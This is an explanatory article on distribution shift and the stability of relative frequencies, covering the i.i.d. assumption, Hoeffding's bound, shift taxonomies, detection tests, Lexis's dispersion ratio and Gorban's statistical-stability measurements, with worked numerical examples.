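# Distribution shift and unstable relative frequencies: does real-world data come from a single true distribution?

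## What it means to assume one data distribution

Most machine learning theory assumes that the data used to build a prediction system and the data it later handles come from the same probability distribution, a fixed assignment of probabilities to every possible observation. Researchers call this supposed source the data-generating distribution. Nobody observes it. People have only a finite record, such as ten years of hospital admissions from which they want to predict the eleventh. Distribution shift occurs when the data a system handles in use follow a different distribution from its training data. A separate, older problem concerns an event's relative frequency, the share of observations so far in which it occurred. Statisticians commonly expect this share to stabilize as the record grows, but for some real processes it may not.

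### The standard setting

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, an algorithm uses examples with known answers to select a prediction rule. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a teacher who wants to predict from homework grades whether a student will pass the final exam. The grades are the input, X, and passing or failing is the outcome, Y. Last year's students, whose results the teacher knows, form the training sample. The rule might be to predict a pass when a student's homework grade is above a threshold.

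A loss function puts a number on each kind of mistake. The simplest one counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Other uses need different losses for different mistakes. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade.

The goal of learning is a low expected loss on a new case from the data-generating distribution. This expected loss is often called the true error, and nobody can compute it because nobody knows the distribution. Only the average loss on the cases in hand can be measured. The assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) links this measured loss to the true error. In Seldin's version, the training pairs come i.i.d. from an "unknown, but fixed distribution", and the new cases come from that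 same distribution.

The i.i.d. assumption has two parts. Independence means that no data point affects another, which fails if students copy each other's homework. Identical distribution means that every data point comes from the same distribution. This fails if the teacher sets a harder exam this year. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, traces the assumption to Jacob Bernoulli, who used it to state his weak law of large numbers. Vovk has no doubt that the assumption is very limited, and he remains uncertain whether it is even a good place to start.

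### A guarantee and its conditions

The i.i.d. assumption gives researchers a precise guarantee from a modest amount of data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data into a training part and a test part as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. The developer builds a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into categories, on the training part and then counts its mistakes on the test part. Under the i.i.d. assumption, each test case is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the classifier's true error. The guarantee limits how far the share of wrong answers in n tosses is likely to stray from that probability.

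Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives an answer:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). For 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. The measured error is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence. If a classifier gets 8% of the test cases wrong, its true error is between roughly 6.6% and 9.4% at that confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The bound depends only on the endpoints of the range of each term, as Hoeffding (1994) notes in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, so the shape of the distribution and the number of input variables do not affect it.

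The developer must have fixed the classifier before looking at the test cases. If someone tries twenty classifiers on the same test set and keeps the best one, its measured error will tend to be too low because the same set was used to select it. According to Seldin, how one uses a test set is what counts, whatever one calls it.

Hoeffding's proof relies on the independence part of the i.i.d. assumption. Ten thousand copies of a single case would give a measured error of either 0% or 100%, however good the classifier, and Seldin warns that for some dependent data the average never approaches its expected value. The general form of the inequality does not require identical distribution. If the test cases are independent but come from a mixture of sources, the measured error still lies close to the average of their separate error probabilities. Identical distribution makes that average equal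 to the error on future cases, so the test result also applies outside the test set.

Suppose a hospital measures an error of 8% on 10,000 of this year's scans, then buys new scanners, and the true error rises to 15% next year. The interval from 6.6% to 9.4% is still correct for this year, but it places no limit on next year's error. A larger test would not have helped, because a million scans from this year would only have shrunk the margin to 0.14 percentage points around this year's error.

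How a developer splits the data can hide distribution shift. Seldin recommends shuffling the data before the split unless their order carries information. For product reviews ordered by time, he suggests training on the earlier reviews and validating on the later ones. Shuffling would put reviews from every period in both the training and test sets, so the test error would measure the average error over the whole period, not the error on reviews written afterwards.

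A reply under the 2019 post *guarantee is another word for assumption*, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a guarantee as "a theorem, a logical implication from assumptions". *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) argues that no finite record can yield a global assumption about the data, such as the i.i.d. assumption, so it has to enter the reasoning as an axiom. The paper concludes that learning with guarantees of this type is mere computation and not genuine learning, which is a much stronger claim than the premise requires. A finite record cannot establish that data are i.i.d., but it can provide strong evidence against it, and people who build prediction systems can act on that evidence.

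### The law of large numbers and the stability of real frequencies

Hoeffding's inequality concerns a fixed number of cases. The classical result about endless sequences is the strong law of large numbers. Let A be an event, such as rain on a given day. Its relative frequency after n days is the number of rainy days so far divided by n:

rₙ(A) = (number of occurrences of A in the first n observations) / n

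If the days are i.i.d. and A has probability p, then with probability one rₙ(A) converges to p as n grows without end.

The theorem guarantees convergence only "with probability one". A fair coin could land heads forever, and the relative frequency of heads would then stay at 1. The theorem allows such sequences, but the set of all sequences that fail to converge to p has probability zero under the assumed model. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, point out that the same set may not have probability zero under a different probability measure. This is one reason why using the theorem to show that real frequencies converge risks being circular.

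Whether the frequency of rain in a city, or of default among borrowers, settles as the record lengthens depends on how rain and borrowers behave. The hypothesis that it does settle is called statistical stability, a term that Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, take from the Ukrainian researcher I. I. Gorban'. They describe it as an "in principle unfalsifiable" belief that the data in hand are the beginning of a sequence whose frequencies and averages converge. A finite record can't refute this belief, because a frequency that has swung between 0.3 and 0.7 for a century could still settle at 0.5 over the next thousand centuries. It can't confirm the belief either, since a frequency that has stayed at 0.5 for a century could start to wander tomorrow. Fröhlich and colleagues quote a remark in which Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are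 the basis of modern probability theory, saw no general reason to believe that a random phenomenon has a definite probability.

They respond by treating convergence and divergence as two idealizations, one suited to records that look steady and the other to records that do not. This framing seems more useful because, although nobody can observe a limit, people can observe whether a running average stabilizes over the period their data cover and choose their model accordingly.

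### Identical, stationary and stable

An event's relative frequency can settle even if its probability keeps changing. Suppose an event occurs with probability 0.2 on odd-numbered days and 0.8 on even-numbered days, each day independently of the others. The days do not share a distribution, so the sequence is not i.i.d. It is also not stationary, because the probability laws of a stationary process do not depend on when one observes it, and here a delay of one day swaps 0.2 and 0.8. Yet over any 2m consecutive days, the expected number of occurrences is 0.2m + 0.8m = m, which is half the days, and the relative frequency settles at 0.5 in the long run. Because the days are independent, Hoeffding's inequality implies that after 10,000 days the relative frequency is within 1.4 percentage points of 0.5 with at least 95% probability.

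Fröhlich and Williamson study models of this kind, with a separate probability at each step, and point out that they can contain hidden heterogeneity, meaning that parts of the sequence may have long-run frequencies that differ from the overall one. A forecaster who knows only the overall frequency of 0.5 can do no better than guess, while one who looks at the calendar can be right on 80% of days.

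Small changes to the rule separate the terms further.

| Rule for the event | Same probability every day? | Independent days? | Stationary? | Long-run relative frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.2 on odd days, 0.8 on even days | No | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| The same alternation, but a fair coin decides at the start which value comes first | Yes, 0.5 | No | Yes | 0.5 |
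| A fair coin decides at the start between 0.2 on all days and 0.8 on all days | Yes, 0.5 | No | Yes | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 in alternating blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … days | No | Yes | No | None: it keeps swinging between about 0.4 and 0.6 |

Under the two rules with a coin toss, the probability of the event on each day is 0.5 for an observer who has not seen the coin. The days are dependent because each observation is evidence of how the coin fell.

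Relative frequencies can settle under a weaker condition than stationarity. Shalizi's lecture notes *Ergodic Properties and Ergodic Limits* define a process as asymptotically mean stationary when, for every event, the average of its probabilities over time has a limit. Every stationary process meets this condition, and so does the odd-and-even rule, whose probabilities average out at 0.5. Under this condition time averages converge with probability one, as Shalizi proves in *The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem*. The limit can differ between runs. When one choice between 0.2 and 0.8 holds for all days, the relative frequency settles at the chosen value and never at 0.5, although each day's probability before the choice is 0.5. With the doubling blocks, the average of the probabilities has no limit, because each new block is longer than all the earlier ones combined and pulls the average back towards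 its own probability.

### Three separate doubts

People who question whether data comes from a single fixed distribution may be making quite different claims, and evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for another.

Finite data can provide direct evidence about the mildest claim, that the distribution changes. A tester selects in advance a set of outcomes that is improbable under every i.i.d. model, and rejects the i.i.d. hypothesis if the data fall in that set. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) obtained a tiny p-value this way for a well-known collection of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, meaning that so extreme a result would be very rare if the digits were i.i.d. He also found what he regards as definitive evidence against the hypothesis in three years of absence records from a Brazilian courier company, and he suggests monitoring new data in a similar way once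 a predictor is in use. A rejection does not by itself show whether dependence or a changing distribution caused it. Telling them apart requires data with dates or places attached, preferably with both inputs and outcomes, so that an analyst can also see which part of the distribution changed. It is also useful to measure the error of one unchanged model year after year. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, cite models that predict income from US census data and, when trained on one year, lose accuracy with every year that follows.

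A stronger claim is that relative frequencies have no limit. A drop in accuracy from one year to the next is weak evidence for this, because the odd-and-even rule also changes from day to day and its frequency still settles. Better evidence would come from long, continuous records of one quantity, where an analyst can check whether the running average fluctuates less and less as the record lengthens. Gorban' (2014), in *Phenomenon of statistical stability*, reports from experiments on physical processes that real processes are in general statistically unstable, but that the instability is significant only over large observation intervals. If he is right, a short record will usually look steady whatever the process does later. Even a very long record cannot disprove a limit, though it can make convergence a poor idealization.

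The most radical claim is that no true distribution exists, not even a changing one. Höltgen and Williamson defend it for predictions about people, but grant that such distributions can be a useful idealization for gambling devices. Measurements bear on this claim only indirectly. A distribution whose probabilities can change every day can fit any record, so no pattern in the data could show that no true distribution exists. A steady frequency does not show that one exists either, since the share of actual borrowers who default can be steady without a true distribution behind it. But observations can show how much a supposedly true probability depends on the analyst's choices. If a person's estimated risk changes substantially when the analyst uses four years of records instead of one, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either period, it is harder to say which estimate is meant to approximate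 the truth.

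## How changes in data are classified

Researchers classify changes in data by which parts of the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y), have changed and which have not. Some parts can change without making a learned prediction rule wrong, so the type of change affects whether a developer can keep or adjust an old model or must train a new one.

### Two ways to factor one distribution

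Probability theory allows two ways of writing the joint distribution as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) describes how common each input is, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each outcome given the input. P(Y) describes how common each outcome is, and P(X|Y) gives the distribution of inputs among cases with a given outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) equals both P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y), so if it changes, at least one factor in each product must change. The main types of distribution shift differ in which factor stays fixed.

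In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model uses people's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke, but the risk for a person with given habits stays the same. A model that estimated this risk correctly needs no revision, although its average error may change because the mix of easy and hard cases is different.

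In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. During a flu epidemic more patients have flu, but those who have it show the usual symptoms. Developers sometimes cause label shift on purpose. Loan defaults are rare, so a developer may discard most of the repaid loans to get a training set with equal numbers of both outcomes. As Storkey explains, the resulting model's probabilities need correcting before anyone uses them on ordinary applicants.

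In conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the probability of the outcome is different for the same input. A recession, for example, can raise the default rate among borrowers whose incomes and debts have not changed.

Label shift and conditional shift overlap. By Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y) / P(X), so a change in P(Y) usually changes P(Y|X) even when P(X|Y) is fixed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the same point. Label shift is a mild case because anyone who knows the new P(Y) can calculate the new P(Y|X).

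### A medical test at two prevalences

Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of people without it (its specificity). These two figures determine P(X|Y), where X is the test result and Y is whether a person has the disease. Now suppose the prevalence, P(Y), rises from 10% to 30%.

| Per 1,000 people | 10% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
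| Ill, positive test | 90 | 270 |
| Healthy, positive test | 90 | 70 |
| Ill, negative test | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy, negative test | 810 | 630 |
| Share of positives who are ill | 50% | 79% |
| Share of negatives who are ill | 1.2% | 4.5% |

The test's positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who are ill, rises from 50% to 79% although the test works exactly as before. A doctor who still tells patients with a positive result that they have a 50% chance of being ill now greatly understates their risk. Monitoring the error rate would not reveal the change, because the test gives a wrong result for 100 people in 1,000 at both prevalences.

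The correction is simple if the doctor knows the new prevalence. The odds of illness before testing have risen from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 27/7, or about 3.86. Multiplying the old odds after a positive test, 1:1, by this factor gives 3.86:1, or a 79% probability of illness. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the general version of this adjustment for classifiers.

The doctor can estimate the new prevalence without diagnosing anyone if sensitivity and specificity have not changed. If 34% of people now test positive, the prevalence π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.34, which gives π = 0.3.

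### Disagreements about the terms

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) covers cases such as sample surveys, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Shimodaira showed that reweighting the observations helps when the model is too simple to express the true relation, and that the unweighted estimate is best when the model is correct and there is plenty of data. His definition of covariate shift mentions only a difference in the input distribution. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues added the condition that P(Y|X) stays fixed, and used "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution.

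Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed standard terms in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* because the existing vocabulary had become confused. They found "concept shift" used for dataset shift in general, and "covariate shift" defined as a change in P(Y|X), although the term usually means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) does not. Their closing summary mistakenly has P(Y|X) unchanged under label shift, which they call prior probability shift, but their formal definition correctly has P(X|Y) unchanged.

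Their scheme ties each type to the direction of causation. In credit card fraud detection, they argue, the user's behavior determines whether there is fraud, so X causes Y. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so Y causes X. They allow covariate shift only in problems where X causes Y, and label shift only where Y causes X. This restriction matters in practice because both factorizations describe a fixed distribution equally well, so the formula alone doesn't show which factor will stay the same when the distribution changes. Storkey argues that a model of P(Y|X) may perform well until something changes, then fail because the change acted on a cause that the model treats as an effect. Assuming that a factor will stay fixed therefore requires some knowledge of how the data arise.

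Other definitions leave causation out. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) calls any change in P(Y) label shift, whether or not P(X|Y) stays the same. By that definition, the smoking ban also causes label shift, since it eventually leads to fewer cancers. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the stricter definitions can overlap too. If a medical test were perfect, a rise in prevalence would leave P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) unchanged, so it would count as both label shift and covariate shift.

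Some names refer to the cause of a change rather than the factor that changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, for example, treat sample selection bias as a possible cause of shift. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approved their loans, so its training data omit everyone it rejected. If approval depended only on the recorded inputs, the result can be covariate shift. If it also depended on a loan officer's unrecorded impression of the applicant, and that impression was informative about repayment, P(Y|X) among approved applicants can differ from P(Y|X) among all applicants.

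### Speed and spread

The types above describe how two distributions differ, but not how the data changed from one to the other. For data that arrive over time, researchers also distinguish sudden, gradual and recurring changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives lending examples of the first two. A new loan policy can suddenly change the relation between applicants and defaults, while rising wages gradually make a model that uses income to rate borrowers less reliable. Storkey describes a recurring change in a university's network traffic, which varies over the year as groups of students come and go.

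The paper on credit scoring classifies the rise in wages as covariate shift, but whether that is correct depends on why wages rose. If people really are richer and a given income still carries the same risk of default, only P(X) has changed. If prices rose as fast as wages, the same income now buys less and probably carries a higher risk of default, so P(Y|X) has changed as well. Storkey would call the second case domain shift, a change in the meaning of a measurement.

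None of these patterns by itself prevents relative frequencies from settling. If an event's probability jumps once from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there, its relative frequency approaches 0.8, because the days before the jump make up an ever smaller share of the record. A regular seasonal cycle averages out, as the odd-and-even rule does. Only changes on ever longer timescales, like the doubling blocks, prevent a limit.

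Changes also differ in how much of the distribution they affect. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) calls a shift sparse if it affects only part of the system that generates the data, however strongly. Covariate shift is sparse, since P(Y|X) does not change. In a dense shift, many small changes affect every part of the distribution. The paper's example is a set of replication studies in which several teams follow the same protocol but differ in many small, unintended ways.

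Under a dense shift, P(Y|X) also changes a little, and it changes most for rare kinds of cases. In the random shift model that Jeong and Rothenhäusler use, the average outcome in a group that makes up 1% of the population typically moves about ten times as far as the average in the whole population, if outcomes vary equally in both. A predictive model can therefore keep its overall accuracy while its predictions for small groups get noticeably worse.

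Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that both factors change together less often than one changes alone, and that such cases are so difficult that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Holzinger and Colletti write that the types rarely occur in isolation, which is more plausible for data collected over several years. A recession, for example, changes both who applies for loans and how likely each applicant is to repay.

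### A wider typology of corruption

In *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2026) develop a broader scheme that covers wrong labels and noisy measurements as well as distribution shift. They describe a learning problem by its loss function, its set of candidate prediction rules and its data distribution, and they call a change to any of these a corruption. A corruption in this sense can be harmless or even useful.

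Most of their results concern changes to the data distribution, which they describe with Markov kernels. A Markov kernel assigns to each original data point a probability distribution over the points that may replace it. In one example, a true 1 stays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise becomes 0, while a true 0 becomes 1 or stays 0 with equal probability. If 10% of the original values are 1, the share of 1s in the corrupted data is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 52%.

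Iacovissi and colleagues sort corruptions by what the kernel alters and what the alteration depends on. If a clerk overlooks one in ten positive diagnoses, the corruption of the label depends only on the true label. If the clerk makes more mistakes on blurred scans, it also depends on the input. Other kernels alter the inputs, or inputs and labels together. The type of corruption affects how hard it is to correct. Iacovissi and colleagues prove that learning from corrupted labels is equivalent to learning from clean data with a different loss function, so a developer who knows the kernel can compensate by changing the loss. When the inputs are corrupt, the equivalent clean problem also has a different set of candidate rules, and the correction is more complicated.

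Iacovissi and colleagues also prove that their framework can represent every change from one probability distribution to another. This provides no evidence about how any real change came about, because a kernel that ignores the original data and draws every point from the new distribution can connect any two distributions. As they note, in general many kernels lead from the same original distribution to the same corrupted one, so comparing the two distributions cannot identify the process that produced the change.

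### Detecting a shift

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For a single numerical variable, such as applicants' income, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every income level, the analyst calculates the share of applicants at or below it last year and this year, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 applicants in each year, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points would occur less than 5% of the time if the distribution had not changed. With 100,000 in each year, the threshold falls to about 0.6 points. A company with that many applicants will therefore detect changes too small to affect its predictions, so it has to judge the size of a change separately from the strength of the evidence for it.

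Testing each variable separately can miss a change in how the variables are related. Income and debt could each have the same distribution as last year even though the people with high debts now have low incomes. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares the averages of a very large set of functions of all the variables jointly, can detect such changes.

A classifier can serve the same purpose. In adversarial validation, the analyst mixes old and new cases, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell old from new, and tests it on the rest. If the two distributions are the same and the groups are equally large, the classifier should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 60% on 1,000 test cases would be very strong evidence of a shift, and the variables that the classifier relies on suggest where to look for it. However, the classifier may pick up an irrelevant difference.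 If a hospital's new scanners print a logo in the corner of every image, a classifier can tell old images from new ones perfectly, whether or not the change affects diagnosis.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) lists several detectors that repeatedly test for changes in data that arrive continuously. The Drift Detection Method tracks a model's error rate and raises an alarm when the rate climbs well above its earlier minimum. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. A gradual change can be hard to detect from one month to the next but obvious when compared with data from three years earlier. For seasonal data, comparing this January with last January avoids false alarms caused by normal seasonal changes.

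Rahman and Tabassum's own system for loan data compares the inputs of neighboring years, but a moderate change leads to an adjustment only if the model's predicted probabilities have also become inaccurate. The lender can't check this until it knows which borrowers defaulted.

### Why unlabeled data cannot reveal a conditional shift

Without further assumptions, it is impossible to detect every kind of shift from the inputs alone. This matters because outcomes often arrive late or are expensive to obtain. An unlabeled sample from the new period is evidence only about the new P(X). Combining that P(X) with any P(Y|X) gives a valid joint distribution with the same distribution of inputs. If P(X) has not changed, even an unlimited supply of unlabeled data will look the same before and after a conditional shift.

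Consider the medical test again, and suppose that the clinic knows only that the share of positive results has risen from 18% to 34%. There are at least three explanations:

- Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The prevalence has risen to 30%, and 79% of people with a positive result are ill.
- Under covariate shift, a positive result still means a 50% chance of illness and a negative result a 1.2% chance. The prevalence is then 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.012, or about 18%.
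- A faulty batch of tests has lowered the specificity to about 72%, and the prevalence is still 10%. Only 26% of people with a positive result are ill.

The clinic would need to respond differently in each case, and testing more people would only measure the 34% more precisely, not show which case applies. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the same point more generally: under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

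Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If a test's sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%, the share of positive results must lie between 10% and 90%, whatever the prevalence. If only 5% of people test positive, P(X|Y) must have changed. The share of positive results can't rule out covariate shift, because covariate shift allows any change in P(X).

Storkey recommends obtaining at least a few outcomes from the new setting. In the example, 50 would probably be enough to distinguish the three explanations. If the clinic checks whether 50 people with positive results are ill, it should find about 40 ill people under label shift, 25 under covariate shift and 13 if the tests are faulty. Chance would usually change these counts by only three or four.

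### Attributing a rise in error

Once outcomes are available, an analyst can divide a rise in a model's error into a part due to the new mix of inputs and a part due to a new relation between inputs and outcomes. Let e(x) be the model's error rate on cases with input x. Then

new error − old error = Σ [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] · e_old(x) + Σ P_new(x) · [e_new(x) − e_old(x)]

where the sums run over all inputs. The first sum is the X part, and the second is the Y|X part.

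Suppose x is the patient's age group in the hospital example, where the model's error rose from 8% to 15% after the hospital bought new scanners. Suppose also that the model used to be wrong on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and that 80% of patients were younger. The old error was then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8%. Now half the patients are younger and the error on older patients has risen to 25%, so the overall error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 15%. If only the mix of patients had changed, the error would have been 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5%. The older mix of patients therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 7 percentage points, and the higher error on older patients accounts for the other 2.5.

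The result depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst first changes the error rates and keeps the old mix, the error rises only from 8% to 9%, and the change in the mix then accounts for 6 points. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the higher error on older patients raises the overall error more when there are more of them, and the analyst has to decide which change to count that joint effect under.

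The choice of inputs matters even more. With age as the only input, the effect of the new scanners falls into the Y|X part. If x were the whole image, the scanners would change P(X), and some or all of their effect would move to the X part. A finding of conditional shift can therefore mean either that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or only that the recorded inputs leave out something that changed. With the whole image as input, the old scanners may also never have produced anything like some of the new images, in which case there is no old error rate for them and the calculation cannot be done.

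### Several distributions in place of one

All these methods replace a single data-generating distribution with two or more, usually one for each period or place. They still assume that the data within each period or place are i.i.d., so the usual tests can detect a shift too often when cases are dependent, as with patients from the same outbreak.

The analyst also chooses where one distribution ends and the next begins. A clinic with 12,000 patients a year can compare years, months or days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect gaps of about 6 percentage points between months, with 1,000 patients each, but only gaps of about 33 points between days, with about 33 patients each. The clinic may choose months because they have enough patients for a useful test, but this is no reason to think that patients come from one distribution throughout March and another in April.

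Some corruptions have a clear original. If a diagnosis is copied wrongly, for example, someone can look up the correct one. A lender that compares 2019 with 2020 has no such original, only two sets of loans with different default rates. Calling the difference a conditional shift assumes that each year had its own true P(Y|X), but the default rates would differ whether or not such distributions existed.

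## Long measured series: do averages settle?

The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet (died 1874) believed that crime rates stay steady from year to year as long as social conditions do not change, an early form of the belief that social data come from true distributions. *Bortkiewicz' Alleged Discovery* (Sheynin, 2008) describes how he brought probability into the study of crime and marriage. His evidence was thin, and John Maynard Keynes complained that Quetelet and others simply asserted this stability (cited in Heiss, *Lexis, Wilhelm*). In the 1870s the German economist and statistician Wilhelm Lexis worked out how to test whether such rates really were stable.

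### Lexis's test of yearly rates

Yearly rates vary by chance even when nothing changes. Suppose an event has a probability of 5% in each of 10,000 independent cases a year. The yearly rate then has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. Lexis divided the spread he observed by the spread that chance alone would produce:

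Q = (observed standard deviation of the yearly rates) / √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the average rate and n is the number of cases per year. If the yearly rates have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, Q is about 3. Lexis interpreted a value near 1 as a sign that the probability is constant and the cases are independent, and a value above 1 as a sign that the probability differs between years. A value below 1 would mean that the cases compensate for each other, as when a quota fixes the yearly total. The French actuary Émile Dormoy had published a similar theory in 1874, but even French statisticians overlooked it at the time.

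The sex ratio at birth varied about as much as chance would predict. Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, a student of Lexis, describes the results in a 1904 review that Sheynin (2018) translated in *Studies in the History of Statistics and Probability*. Lexis took monthly births in 34 Prussian districts over two years, which gave 24 ratios per district, and found that the spread agreed with chance in all but a few districts. Yearly births in English counties and French departments gave similar results, as did the ratio of boys to girls among children who died before about age five.

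Most other series of population statistics and "moral statistics", which covered matters such as crime and suicide, varied more than chance would allow. For deaths at later ages, for example, the variation in the ratio of males to females was often many times too large. Lexis found no series of this kind that varied less than expected by chance.

Q also has a margin of error. According to Heiss, Aleksandr Chuprov showed in 1922 that if the probability is constant, a statistic equivalent to Q² has an average of 1 and a variance of about 2/(m − 1) over m periods. With Lexis's 24 months, Q would then fall between about 0.84 and 1.14 in roughly two thirds of districts. A value of 1.1 in one district is therefore no evidence of change, but 3 is very strong evidence against independent cases with a constant probability.

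### Why small numbers look stable

Lexis separated the variation in a rate into a part due to chance and a part due to changes in the underlying probability. The variances of the two parts add up to the total variance. In the example, 0.65² − 0.22² is about 0.61², so the probability varies with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points around its average of 5%. More cases reduce only the part due to chance. The table shows how Q changes with the number of cases if the probability varies by the same amount.

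| Cases per year | Spread from chance alone (points) | Observed spread (points) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 | 2.26 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 28 |

In a town with 100 cases a year, it would take more than a thousand years of records for the excess in Q² to reach twice its standard error, while in a country with a million cases the excess could be visible almost at once. In real data, Lexis likewise found that the excess was largest where he had the most observations, and that the stability sometimes became almost normal when he divided the material into smaller groups. Bortkiewicz's review counts this discovery and its explanation among Lexis's main achievements.

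Bortkiewicz became known for an 1898 booklet on what he called the law of small numbers, though Sheynin argues that the "law" was only a principle, without a mathematical expression. In it he showed that counts of rare events, including suicides and deaths from horse kicks, agreed very well with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur when their average rate is constant. This agreement is weak evidence that the rates were constant. If an army unit loses one man a year on average and the underlying rate varies by 12% between years, as in the table, Q is only about 1.007, close to the 1 expected for a constant rate.

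### What a high ratio leaves open

Lexis attributed a Q above 1 to a changing probability, but it can have other causes. Bortkiewicz studied cases that share a fate, such as travelers who may die in the same accident. If cases came in groups of nine that always shared an outcome, there would be only a ninth as many independent cases, and Q would be 3 even with a constant probability of 5%.

A Q of 1 does not show that the probability is constant either. Under the earlier rule, an event has probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. In blocks of 100 days, its frequency has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, while the formula for a constant probability of 0.5 gives 5 points, so Q is 0.8. If both probabilities also move up or down together from block to block, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the total standard deviation becomes √(4² + 3²) = 5 points and Q is 1, although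 the probability changes both within blocks and between them.

According to Sheynin, Chuprov's later work left hardly anything of Lexis's theory. The basic comparison outlasted the theory of what each value of Q means. Heiss traces the comparison's connection to the chi-square test and to the F-test, which statisticians still use to compare variation between groups with variation within them.

For most social rates, Lexis had good evidence against the simplest model, in which cases are independent and share one fixed probability. He had not shown that the rates' long-run averages fail to settle. If the yearly probabilities in the example vary independently around 5%, the average over 100 years has a standard error of 0.065 points instead of 0.022. The average still approaches 5%, but reaching the same precision takes nine times as many years. Whether an average settles depends on how the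 changes in one year are related to those in later years and decades, and Q does not depend on the order of the years.

### Gorban's measurements

Igor Gorban' tested statistical stability by studying how running averages behave as a record gets longer. Let Yₙ be the average of the first n measurements. His instability parameter compares the variation in these running averages with the variation in single measurements:

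γ_N = (expected variance of Y₁, …, Y_N around their own mean) / (average variance of a single measurement)

Gorban' calls a process statistically stable with respect to its average if γ_N approaches zero as N grows. He defines a second parameter in the same way for the running standard deviation, because a series can have a steady average while the size of its fluctuations keeps changing.

His benchmark is white noise, a series of uncorrelated measurements with constant variance. By his formula, γ for white noise is about 0.033 after 100 measurements, 0.0055 after 1,000 and 0.0008 after 10,000. He often reports h, the ratio of γ for the real series to γ for white noise of the same length.

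| Series | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage in a city's electricity supply | 60 hours | Unstable, with no time given for the departure |
| Earth's magnetic field near Moscow | 13 years | Statistical forecasts problematic beyond several months, practically impossible over several years |
| Height and period of Black Sea waves | September 2001 to December 2003 | Statistical forecasts practically impossible beyond 10–12 hours |
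| Water temperature in Posyet Bay, Pacific Ocean | October 2010 to May 2011 | Unstable very quickly |
| Air temperature in Moscow and Kyiv | 1949–1992 and 1881–1992 | Noticeably unstable after a few weeks |
| Rainfall in Moscow and Kyiv | Same years | Practically stable for many decades |
| X-rays from the source GRS 1915+105 | 13 years | Average and standard deviation unstable after a month |
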